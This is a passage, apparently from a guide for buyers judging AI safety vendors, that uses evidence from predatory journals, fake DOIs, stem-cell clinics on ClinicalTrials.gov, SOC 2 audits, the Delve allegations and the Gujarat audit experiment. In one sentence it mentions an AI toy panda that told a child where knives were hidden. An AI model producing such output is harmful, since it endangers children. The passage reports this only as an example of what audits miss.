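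The sting also lets us test another sign, whether a selective index covers the journal, without relying on Beall's list. A reader who evidently worked for one such index, Web of Science, commented under the first Scholarly Kitchen article that the index covered 3 of the 157 journals that accepted the paper and 36 of the 98 that rejected it. The likelihood ratio is (3/157)/(36/98), or about 0.05, so a listing is more reassuring than anything in Shamseer's table. The commenter's employer sells the index, and many of the journals had never applied to it. Even so, an author learns far more by looking a journal up in the index than by reading the journal's claims about itself. A journal's own claim to have an impact factor had a ratio of only 0.59, even though official impact factors came from the same company as the index.

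Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues (2017), in *Predatory journals recruit fake editor*, tested whether journals would appoint an unqualified editor. They invented a scholar called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud"), gave her fake degrees and no journal articles, and applied on her behalf to the editorial boards of 360 journals, 120 each from Beall's List, the DOAJ and Journal Citation Reports, the register of official impact factors. Forty of the journals on Beall's List appointed her, compared with eight from the DOAJ and none from Journal Citation Reports. Four journals made her editor-in-chief immediately. One noticed that her letter contradicted her CV about a degree but appointed her anyway.

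Journals on Beall's List were therefore five times as likely as the DOAJ's to appoint Szust, the fake editor. Beall's List defines the suspects here too, but Beall didn't use this test to compile it, so the result is independent evidence that his suspicions had some basis. Two-thirds of the suspect journals didn't appoint her, and most of those never replied, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a journal is sound. The DOAJ's own clean-up was also incomplete. It later removed at least 39 of its 120 sampled journals, but six of the eight that had appointed Szust were still in the directory in March 2017.

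### Why spelling stopped working

A sign's likelihood ratio can change once sellers have an easy way to remove the sign. In 2014 a careless publisher had to pay for an editor or write good English to get a homepage without mistakes, and most did neither. A chatbot can now correct the text in seconds. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, a 2026 guide for doctors in Malaysia, warns that poor language and crude websites are no longer reliable signs, because generative AI can produce a polished site, invented editorial content and convincing policies. The guide offers no new count, but if the rate of mistakes among predatory journals also fell to 6%, the ratio would drop from 11 to 1.

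Asking for manuscripts by email had a ratio of 35, and that sign is nearly as easy to remove. A publisher can install a submission form without improving its peer review. The size of a ratio is therefore a poor guide to how long the sign will last. A sign lasts if removing it would force the seller to improve or to win over someone it doesn't control.

That is why asking a named editor still works. An author can find the editor through the university's directory and ask whether they agreed to serve. A predatory publisher can write a flattering biography for free but can't control the editor's answer. The Google search that Shamseer and colleagues used is a weaker check, because AI can also help fabricate online profiles. Nobody seems to have measured how well asking editors directly separates good journals from bad, so its advantage rests on this reasoning and not on a ratio of 36.

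Asking a listed editor to confirm their role may not expose a predatory journal. Szust would have confirmed that she was an editor, because she had applied to be one, yet one journal made her editor-in-chief "with no responsibilities". An author who writes to an editor should therefore also ask what the editor does, such as how many papers they handled last year and how many they rejected. At least 11 journals kept Szust's name on their websites after she had withdrawn, and one journal listed her even though she had never applied to it.

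### Checklists that count every sign equally

*Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* (Cukier, Helal and colleagues, 2020) found 93 checklists in journals, on university library websites and on YouTube. The checklists had 11 items on average, and most took under five minutes to complete. Only two gave some items more weight than others, and only 15 explained what to do with the answers.

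An unweighted checklist discards most of what Shamseer and colleagues measured. Email submission and a promise of rapid publication are both on their own list of 13 signs, and each would count as one point, although the first has a ratio of 35 and the second 2.5. Multiplying all the ratios together would overstate the evidence, because a publisher that saves money on proofreading probably saves it on images and software too, so the second and third signs of cost-cutting add little to the first.

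Cukier and colleagues rated only three of the 93 checklists as evidence-based, and Shamseer's was not among them. The rating covers how a checklist was developed, including whether its developers gathered data and tested it on users, and a checklist could meet one criterion by fitting on a single page. It doesn't measure whether the checklist classifies journals correctly. *Ranking Predatory Journals* (Dadkhah and Bianciardi, 2016), the source of one of the three, proposed a weighted score and illustrated it on three journals. The two that scored badly were on Beall's List, which the paper presented as confirmation of its approach. Some circularity is forgivable in Shamseer's sample of 93 journals, but three journals confirm very little. Cukier and colleagues also found one checklist in a journal that may itself be predatory.

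The lists used to check journals lean towards weak signs because these are easier to verify. Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, examined 198 criteria from two lists of bad journals and two lists of good ones. They could verify 48 of the 54 criteria about transparency, such as whether a journal publishes a policy, from a single source, but 13 of the 23 criteria about peer review needed a subjective judgement. They point out that easily verified criteria are also easier for journals to meet.

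### Fights over the lists

Beall worked alone, years before an international group agreed on a definition of a predatory journal. In 2015 Beall added Frontiers, a well-known Swiss publisher, to the list. Beall took the whole list down in January 2017, but disputes over it continued. Vít Macháček and Martin Srholec used an old copy to study suspect journals in Scopus, a large research database, and Frontiers demanded that the journal *Scientometrics* retract their paper. In its letter, Frontiers called the list "biased, unreliable, unvalidated, and unavailable", according to Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers demand* (2021).

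The editor retracted the paper that September, partly because it relied on a blacklist without a control group. Srholec called the decision political and "likely driven by business interests". A group of the journal's distinguished reviewers and medal winners also objected, in *Retraction of Predatory publishing in Scopus : evidence on cross-country differences lacks justification* (2023). The blacklist did have faults, and the authors had acknowledged its limits. But they also pointed to three earlier papers in the same journal that had used it the same way, so the retraction looks more like a response to the complaint than to the method.

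Other lists don't agree on which journals are bad. Strinzel and colleagues compared an updated version of Beall's List with the lists of good and bad journals sold by the company Cabells, and found that Cabells had only 234 of Beall's 1,404 stand-alone journals. They also found 37 journals that were in both Cabells' blacklist and the DOAJ. *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022) reports that Cabells had since fixed internal errors and that 11 of those 37 were no longer on its blacklist. The choice of list affects researchers. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes a screening exercise in which the number of questionable journals fell by 120 when the screeners switched from Beall's lists to Cabells'.

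Studies can get cleaner groups by leaving out disputed cases. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) takes its suspect journals from Cabells but discards any that are also in the DOAJ or Web of Science. The remaining suspects are more likely to be actually predatory, but the journals that an author would find hardest to judge are gone, so any warning sign will seem more reliable in the study than it is in use.

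The lists may not have taken much business away from their targets. *Predatory journals*, a study of publication records, found that journals on Beall's List kept growing in much the same pattern as those in the DOAJ. A month after the sting, Bohannon knew of only one confirmed closure. The sting had more effect on the organisations that vouch for journals. The DOAJ removed 114 titles, and the publishers' association expelled two members and put Sage under review.

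### Screening by AI

Human reviewers can't keep up with thousands of journals, so Acuña and two colleagues trained an AI system on the DOAJ's past decisions to do a first pass. They used it to screen nearly 15,200 open-access journals and published the results in *Science Advances* in August 2025. The system uses a journal's website and editorial board, but also its publication record, which a publisher can't correct with a better homepage. Questionable journals published unusually many articles, for example, and their authors cited themselves unusually often.

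The system flagged 1,437 journals. The researchers concluded that 1,092 of these were questionable and 345 were not, and that it had missed about 1,780 others, as Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals* reports. These figures allow some further arithmetic:

- About 2,870 of the 15,200 journals were questionable, or 19%.
- The system caught 1,092 of those, or 38%.
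- It wrongly flagged 345 of the roughly 12,300 sound journals, or 2.8%.
- The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 38/2.8, or about 14.

A flag raises the chance that a journal is questionable from 19% to 76%, so it helps in deciding which journals a person should look at first. The absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 13%, and an author who treats an unflagged journal as safe will be wrong about one time in eight.

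These numbers are all estimates, because human experts reviewed only a subset of the journals. The training data also reflect the DOAJ's view of what a bad journal is, much as Shamseer's sample reflected Beall's. Acuña says that people should make the final decision. According to The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, he founded a company that develops AI tools for research integrity, so he has a commercial interest in the field. The public could not use the system when the study came out.

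### What carries over to AI safety, and what doesn't

For any sign, a buyer can ask whether a bad vendor's website would show it too. "We test our models rigorously" is probably the equivalent of "we use peer review", which 96% of the suspected predatory journals claimed. If a vendor names an outside expert or a satisfied customer, the buyer can contact that person without going through the vendor and ask what they did, as an author does with a named editor. Phoning another council, as suggested for English buyers, is one way to do this.

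Stings carry over even better to some products. A company considering a filter can send it harmful messages the vendor has never seen, mixed with harmless ones so that a filter that blocks everything fails. PIRG's testers did something similar when they talked to the toys. As in the Szust sting, a failure is more informative than a pass.

Checklists of warning signs will become outdated faster for AI products than they did for journals, because AI vendors can use a published list to see what to fix and have the tools to fix wording and documents immediately. Buyers should also expect false alarms about small firms. A three-person company with a plain website and no compliance department may still sell a filter that works.

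The comparison with AI safety products fails first because there is too little data. Shamseer and colleagues compared 93 suspected predatory journals with 199 presumed legitimate ones. Nobody has a similar collection of AI safety products known to be good or bad, so nobody can calculate such ratios for their warning signs. There are also only a few large developers, too few for this kind of statistics even if everyone agreed on which were careless.

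Predatory journals are also easy to spot in one respect, because most of the suspected ones in 2014 were run cheaply. Their median fee was $100, against $1,866 for the open-access journals, and several of the best warning signs were simply signs of a low budget. A large AI company can afford good editors, real experts and real research. None of the signs in Shamseer's table has an equivalent that would catch such a company misleading buyers with a true claim about something that hardly matters.

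AI safety is also harder to test than peer review. Peer review is a fairly definite promise, and submitting a fake paper tests directly whether anyone notices its flaws. A developer that calls its model safe is partly making a promise about future situations, including some that no buyer could stage.

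## What does a DOI or a registry entry prove?

A vendor can make a safety claim look more established by filing it with an organisation that issues a number. Research papers get DOIs, clinical trials get registry entries, and medical device factories get registration numbers from the US government. A buyer can look up these numbers, and the organisations that issue them are real, but they mostly check whether the filing is in order, not whether its contents are true.

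### How a DOI comes to exist

The DOI 10.1201/9781003455332 belongs to a book called *Yak Milk*. A registration agency assigns the part before the slash, called the prefix, to a publisher, and the publisher chooses the rest.

Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains how publishers register DOIs. A publisher joins one of 12 registration agencies, of which Crossref is the largest. For each paper, it sends the agency a record, called metadata, with the title, authors, date and web address. Anyone who then enters the DOI on the DOI Foundation's website lands on the paper's web page. The purpose of the system is to keep the DOI working if that page moves, which the publisher does by updating the record.

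When a publisher applies to join Crossref, staff look at what it publishes, whether another member has already registered the same titles, and whether there are suitable pages to link to. Nobody at Crossref checks whether a paper is true or whether anyone reviewed it. Crossref doesn't correct the records either, and its published principles include the statement "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way".

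A Crossref blog post with figures from 2012 lists things that have DOIs, including the *South Park* film, a pornographic film, a famous hoax article on literary theory and a fake article about a "Google-Based Alien Detector". In the post, Crossref criticizes the "cargo-cult practice" of taking the mere presence of a DOI as a sign of authority.

Crossref maintains a DOI, 10.5555/12345678, that leads to an invented article in the *Journal of Psychoceramics* by a fictitious professor named Josiah Carberry. Crossref's *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs* explains that the staff use it to test their systems. The DOI is properly registered, so it passes every test for a real DOI even though the article is invented.

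### Invented DOIs

Some DOIs are fake and were never registered. Jonathan Clark, the managing agent of the DOI Foundation, describes the main schemes in EIDR's *‘Dodgy,’ ‘Fake,’ ‘Made Up’* (2025). Predatory journals print made-up numbers to attract authors who will pay a fee. Unauthorised websites issue lookalike numbers, often to small publishers that think they can't afford a real registration agency. Flat-earthers and others who promote nonsense put fake DOIs on their papers. Clark sends legal notices and complains to the companies that host the websites, but the sites usually return.

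A buyer can test a DOI by copying it into the search box on the DOI Foundation's website. Clicking on it isn't enough, because a forger can attach an ordinary link to a fake number. The buyer should ignore any other site that offers to look the number up, since lookalike sites often add a letter to "doi" or replace the ".org" ending. Some fakes are obvious without a search, because a real DOI begins with "10.", followed by four or five digits and a slash. Crossref has seen a fake that began with 7.

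A DOI that leads to an error may still be an honest mistake. Some publishers print a DOI on a paper and never register it. In September 2012, people made 378,790 attempts to follow DOIs under one prefix, and 377,001 failed. By that November, the prefix's owner had registered only 349 DOIs. A buyer who gets an error should ask the vendor before suspecting fraud.

### Real DOIs with a price or false citations

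Predatory journals also sell real DOIs as if they were a mark of quality. Zielinski (2025), in *Open access (78) Q3 What is your experience of OA*, describes an invitation from a medical journal that said it charged no publication fee, "Only DOI Fee", which was $220. Zielinski, president of the World Association of Medical Editors, puts the publisher's cost for a DOI at about $1. The journal refused to publish without one, saying a DOI "gives international visibility". Zielinski concluded that the charge was a publication fee under another name.

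Most publishers send Crossref metadata that includes a list of each paper's references, which other services use to count citations. A publisher can falsify this list by adding references that don't appear in the paper. Readers never see these references, but they raise the citation counts of the people or journals cited.

*Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation that began after one article gathered 107 citations in under two months but only 62 downloads. Most of the citations came from three journals owned by one Indian publisher. The team counted the references in 3,506 of the publisher's articles and compared the totals with the numbers registered at Crossref. At least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references, or 9%, were not in the articles.

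Carelessness explains some of these. One article's list of 150 references, for example, was in the metadata twice. But the extra references mostly benefited two researchers, one of whom gained 3,103 citations, which is hard to explain as an accident. Dimensions, a service that counts citations, had picked up at least 1,016 of the 5,978 false references but not all of them, so the effect on published citation counts was smaller than the total.

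*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) describes a later and much larger case. The team found at least 80,205 false references in the records of the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, all citing the journal's own papers. The false references affected 2,782 articles, or 87% of those the team could compare. One paper gained 6,059 citations, though the team saw no reason to blame its authors.

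If a vendor advertises its citation count, a buyer can open a few of the citing papers and search for the reference. This takes minutes and would have exposed the inflated counts in both cases.

### Papers that authors deposit themselves

A vendor can get a real DOI without publishing in any journal. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets researchers upload papers, data and software. An upload goes online as soon as its author presses "publish", and the DOI follows within seconds. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Zenodo* notes that the repository does not peer-review uploads.

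Zenodo's policy page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* bars material whose main purpose is to sell products or paid consultations, as well as papers with false claims of peer review. Another page, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, requires every deposit to rest on research that its authors did. But uploads appear immediately, so staff may catch a violation only after the author has the DOI. Zenodo's managers know about the problem, and a 2025 talk about Zenodo at CERN had the tagline "Keeping Open Science open - but not to spam, scams, and scholarly shams."

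Suppose a company that sells a chatbot filter writes a 12-page "safety framework" and uploads it one morning. By lunchtime its website can truthfully say that the framework is "published", with a DOI and an academic-style citation. A company with a good filter could do the same just as easily, and for good reasons. The DOI is therefore almost no evidence of whether the filter is good (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). This example is invented because the well-documented abuses come from publishing and medicine. Nearly every predatory journal, for instance, has an ISSN, which is similarly weak evidence of quality.

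Preprint servers such as arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, screen papers more actively but don't peer-review them. Volunteers moderate the submissions, and lately much of their attention has gone to AI-written text. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension from arXiv. Moderators look for signs such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

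This rule removes some very bad papers, but passing it is only weak evidence of quality. In a study reported by The Next Web, one paper in 277 had at least one fake reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Even at the higher rate, 276 papers in 277 would pass a check for fake references, whatever the quality of the research. A vendor can publish a badly designed test of its product in which every reference is real.

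### Clinics on ClinicalTrials.gov

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public register of medical studies run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It opened in 2000 and had about 255,000 entries by September 2017. It is meant to show which studies exist and what became of them, and many patients also use it to find a trial to join.

Clinics that sold unapproved stem-cell treatments have listed studies on ClinicalTrials.gov and charged patients to take part. Turner (2017), in *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies*, examined such entries from US businesses. According to the Daily Herald's *Unapproved stem cell treatments touted on federal database*, Turner found at least 18 of these studies. Seven of the entries disclosed that patients had to pay. The other 11 did not, and Turner learned of the charges from other public information.

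Most legitimate trials don't charge participants, but these clinics often charged thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. One entry sought 3,000 participants for a treatment that was supposed to help with conditions from Parkinson's disease to erectile dysfunction. According to EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions*, the entry didn't mention that each participant would pay $6,000 or more. Full enrolment would have brought in at least $18 million.

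Three women had already gone blind after a Florida clinic, which charged each of them $5,000, injected stem cells from fat into their eyes. Two of them thought they were in a clinical trial because they had found the procedure on the register, according to KFF Health News' *Experimental Stem Cell Treatment Leaves Three Women Blind*. A patient advocate quoted by Cancer Support Community (2017) also misunderstood the register, recommending it because it listed "peer reviewed trials registered with government".

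Registry staff check what researchers submit for apparent errors, gaps and inconsistencies, and send back entries with major problems, as Wolf, Yu and colleagues (2017) explain in *ClinicalTrials.gov*. A clinic can pass that check by filling in the form completely and consistently. The clinic largely chose its own answer on whether a treatment needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

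Turner wanted the NIH to screen studies before listing them and to confirm that the FDA had allowed them to proceed where the law required its permission. The NIH used disclaimers instead. It had already put one on the homepage in March 2017, after the report on the three women but before Turner's paper. In September it added a notice to the top of every entry saying that a listing does not mean the government has reviewed the study (Wolf, Ide and Koufopoulos, 2017, in *ClinicalTrials.gov*). The site was already being redesigned after research with its users, so Turner's paper may not have prompted the notice.

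CIRM, California's stem-cell agency, reported that Turner had told an interviewer that a disclaimer "simply isn't sufficient". In June 2019, a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence complained that little or nothing had changed. The study's sponsor or investigator is still responsible for accuracy and for obeying the law, according to NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026).

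Eighteen entries out of 255,000 is a tiny share, but the problem was more common among stem-cell trials. Fung, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research*, studied 1,052 trials of new stem-cell treatments and found that known "stem cell tourism" clinics had registered 48 of them, or about one in 22. The rate in the part of a register that a buyer uses can be much higher than the average for the whole register.

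The register also appears to have been a minor sales tool on the clinics' own websites. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* (Cook, Richey and colleagues, 2021) looked at 59 clinics in the southwestern United States and found that only four mentioned registered trials, while 42 used patient testimonials.

Twenty-one of the clinics cited a total of 261 journal articles. Only two of the articles came from journals suspected of being predatory, so a patient who checked the journals would have found almost nothing wrong. But only six articles, or 2%, gave direct evidence for the treatment that the clinic sold. The others included studies of animals, other diseases and different kinds of cells. Buyers of AI products should likewise compare what a cited paper studied with the product on offer, because a sound paper about one model or one type of attack may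 provide little evidence about that product.

### FDA "registration certificates"

Companies that make or distribute medical devices for the US market generally have to register with the FDA every year. Some then display an "FDA registration certificate", often with the agency's logo, but the FDA doesn't issue such certificates to device companies. Other businesses produce them, and in March 2021 the agency wrote to ask 25 of these businesses to stop, according to Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration “Certificates”*.

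The registrations themselves can be valid. FDA staff in China contact newly registered factories there to confirm that they make medical devices, intend to ship them to the United States and have given a correct address. These checks don't include testing the devices. In a bulletin about the certificates, the FDA says that an entry in its registration database "does not indicate anything other than that the establishment has provided certain information".

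Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a medical device company that uses its registration to create an impression of official approval has misbranded its product, even if the registration number is real. An entry in the FDA's registration database shows only that the company filed a form. The FDA lists the devices it has approved or cleared in separate databases, which buyers can search by product or company name using the instructions on its consumer page.

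### What AI vendors can cite

Registration generally shows that something was filed, who filed it and when. The agency knows which member sent in a record, but the authors' names are whatever that member typed, so even a fictional academic like Professor Carberry can be listed as an author. In a review, someone with the power to reject the contents has judged them. When a vendor cites an official-looking number, the buyer should find out whether anyone had that power and what they judged.

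Patents involve both registration and review. "Patent pending" means a company has applied and the patent office has not yet decided. A granted patent is better evidence, because an examiner has judged the invention to be new and not obvious. But examiners don't test how well a filter catches harmful messages, and a new filtering method can work worse than an old one.

Membership in a standards body shows only that a company joined, often by paying a fee. The company's engineers may do useful work there, and may even help write an AI safety standard that its own product doesn't meet. A buyer should ask which standard the product meets and who tested it.

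Public AI registers, in which companies or government agencies describe the systems they sell or use, most resemble ClinicalTrials.gov. Unless a register's operators publish what they check, a buyer should assume that an entry repeats what the vendor or its customer wrote. Legislators setting up a register could borrow from both American examples by putting a disclaimer on every entry and making it illegal to present an entry as approval. The disclaimer alone would be weaker, because a vendor can quote its register number in a sales brochure and leave the disclaimer out.

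### What a dated entry can expose

Registers are still useful because they make it harder for a company to change its story without anyone noticing. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions of each entry and, according to its *What's New* page, introduced a tool in December 2017 for comparing any two of them. In a talk, Zarin (2017), then the register's director, pointed out that readers can see a study's original outcome measures as well as its current ones. If researchers set out to test whether a drug reduces pain, find that it doesn't, and then report only that patients slept better, a reader can see the switch.

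An AI register could work the same way. A vendor might first claim that its filter stops 95% of attacks, then revise the entry to 95% of "common" attacks. A buyer who can see both versions can ask why the vendor narrowed the claim. Zenodo also dates its deposits and supports new versions, so even a self-deposited safety framework can help a buyer see what the vendor used to promise. If a vendor registers its test plan before testing, buyers can also compare the plan with the reported results.

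Registry entries also let readers see which trials haven't reported results. None of the 48 trials registered by stem-cell tourism clinics had reported results when Fung and colleagues looked. Missing results alone don't prove a trial was a sham, because only 179 of the 393 completed trials in their sample had published results, and some of the clinics' trials may still have been running.

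## What is a certificate worth when the vendor pays the auditor?

A certificate should be better evidence than a registry entry, because an auditor has looked at the company and could have refused to approve it. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for refusing will lose clients. A buyer therefore needs to know what the auditor examined and whether the auditor had more to lose by being strict or lenient.

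### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a company protects the data it handles for its customers. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For example, a company could pass a Type I audit with a rule that departing employees lose their access the same day. For Type II, the auditor would pick some people who had left and check when their accounts closed.

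Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* explains that only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report. State boards grant the licences. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes the standards and runs a peer-review programme in which accountants check other firms' work, but membership is voluntary and is not a licence, as the website SOC 2 Auditors points out. Enrolment in peer review proves little at first, because a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. NASBA's *Professional Standards Spotlight* explains that the AICPA's independence rules cover work such as SOC 2 reports as well as financial audits, but the rules don't stop a client from choosing and paying its auditor.

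ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how a company manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, has put people in charge of it, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects the problems it finds. Private certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, which publishes the standard with IEC. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, checks that certification bodies are competent, but unaccredited businesses can sell certificates too.

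Neither document measures how safely a model behaves. If the maker of the stuffed panda that listed hiding places for knives had applied for both, the SOC 2 auditor would have asked who could access recordings of the child's voice. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have asked whether the company had a procedure for assessing risks to children and followed it. The panda could still have listed the hiding places after both audits, because neither standard limits what a model may say. A SOC 2 report is useful to a buyer who worries about leaked recordings, but a vendor that offers one as proof of AI safety is citing evidence about data security.

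### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT dropouts, sold software that was supposed to get companies through such audits in days. It had been valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers, DeepDelver, accused the company of faking compliance. The group's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and let customers publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work on them.

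*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by the whistleblowing software vendor WeMoral, gives figures from a leaked spreadsheet. According to those figures, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used the same text with a different company name and logo. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, with the same missing word, and their test data included the same string of random letters. The post also reports an allegation that auditors' conclusions were written before the clients handed over any evidence.

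Delve denied the accusations. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It also said a "malicious actor" had bought access under false pretences and taken internal data.

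Templates would explain identical headings and descriptions of common controls. But if the group counted correctly, 259 unrelated companies had the same random letters as test data, which templates would not explain. Infinity Compliance, however, describes the leaked files as drafts, which an auditor can rewrite before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own notes would settle the matter. Even if Delve's reply were entirely true, it would be little comfort to buyers, because it would mean that licensed auditors had signed any near-identical reports.

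The anonymous customers behind DeepDelver were unhappy with Delve, but they also admit fault. They say they adopted security policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. According to them, Delve first asked one of them for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 on hearing about a competitor. For that price, it offered to include ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if everything else had been free, the testing would have cost $30 an hour. A customer who accepts such an offer has some reason to doubt what it is buying, but the customer's own clients see only the report.

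Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped it in early April. Several clients said they were moving to rivals, and Delve offered free repeat audits. According to WeMoral, a class action in a California federal court named Delve on April 21 over "sham security audits". None of these events proves that the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

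The accountancy profession responded without naming Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told its reviewers in May that a firm breaches professional standards if it produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests instead of tailoring each audit. It also warned that reading one file is often not enough and suggested comparing about five from different partners in the firm. This is sensible because a copied report can look good on its own.

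The allegations mainly concern SOC 2, but Delve's AWS Marketplace listing also offers help with ISO 42001. Companies can therefore buy the same kind of shortcut for an AI certificate, whether or not anyone has abused it.

### Repeating the audits in Gujarat

The Delve dispute is about paperwork, so it can't show how often auditors paid by their clients get the facts wrong. Finding that out requires repeating the audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

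Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

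The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
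- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good.

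| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a passing result. Under the usual system, of every 100 readings, about 44 actually exceeded the limit, and auditors passed 29 of those. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, the ratio is 29/44, or about 0.65. Under the reformed system it is about 0.14. If a buyer thinks a reading is as likely as not to be over the limit, a pass from an auditor hired by the plant would lower that chance from 50% to only 39%, while a pass under the reforms would lower it to 12%.

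About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit. Plants under the reforms also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few heavily polluting plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

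Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's habits explain this well, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

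### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, with too few plants to test each one separately. They can rule out that the reforms simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their share of passing readings was 18 percentage points lower at the plants in the reformed system. Extra income doesn't explain the difference either, because a firm that became honest once it had more money would have been honest under both systems.

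Of the reform's parts, the accuracy bonus has the best separate evidence. Reported pollution at the reformed plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the comparison plants showed no such jump. This is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, because anything else that changed for the reformed group at that moment could have caused the jump. The bonus also can't explain the whole effect, since the reform had already raised reported pollution in the first year, before the bonus existed. The repeat visits seem to have mattered too, because auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the usual system.

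The case for random assignment and central payment rests more on reasoning. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. An auditor who faces checks may still want a reputation for leniency if plants choose their auditors. An auditor assigned at random will skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Each argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

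Gujarat later adopted much of the design statewide. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, adds that software now picks the auditor and that plants pay a fixed price. So the audited company can still pay for the audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. The experiment didn't test this version, and it tested the original for only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

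A regulator or a group of large buyers could do something similar with SOC 2 by drawing auditors from a list, fixing their fee and having someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. Much of what a SOC 2 auditor tests is easy to recheck, such as whether a laptop's disk is encrypted. Rechecking a claim that a model is safe would be much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure safety. Outside evaluators of the largest AI developers face this problem too, and they also have limited access.

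### Trust seals and adverse selection

Every highly polluting plant in Gujarat needed an audit, but when certification is voluntary, buyers also have to consider who applies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, mostly relied on what applicants told it about themselves. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with results from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that tested websites' downloads for spyware and signed up to the sites to see whether they sent junk mail.

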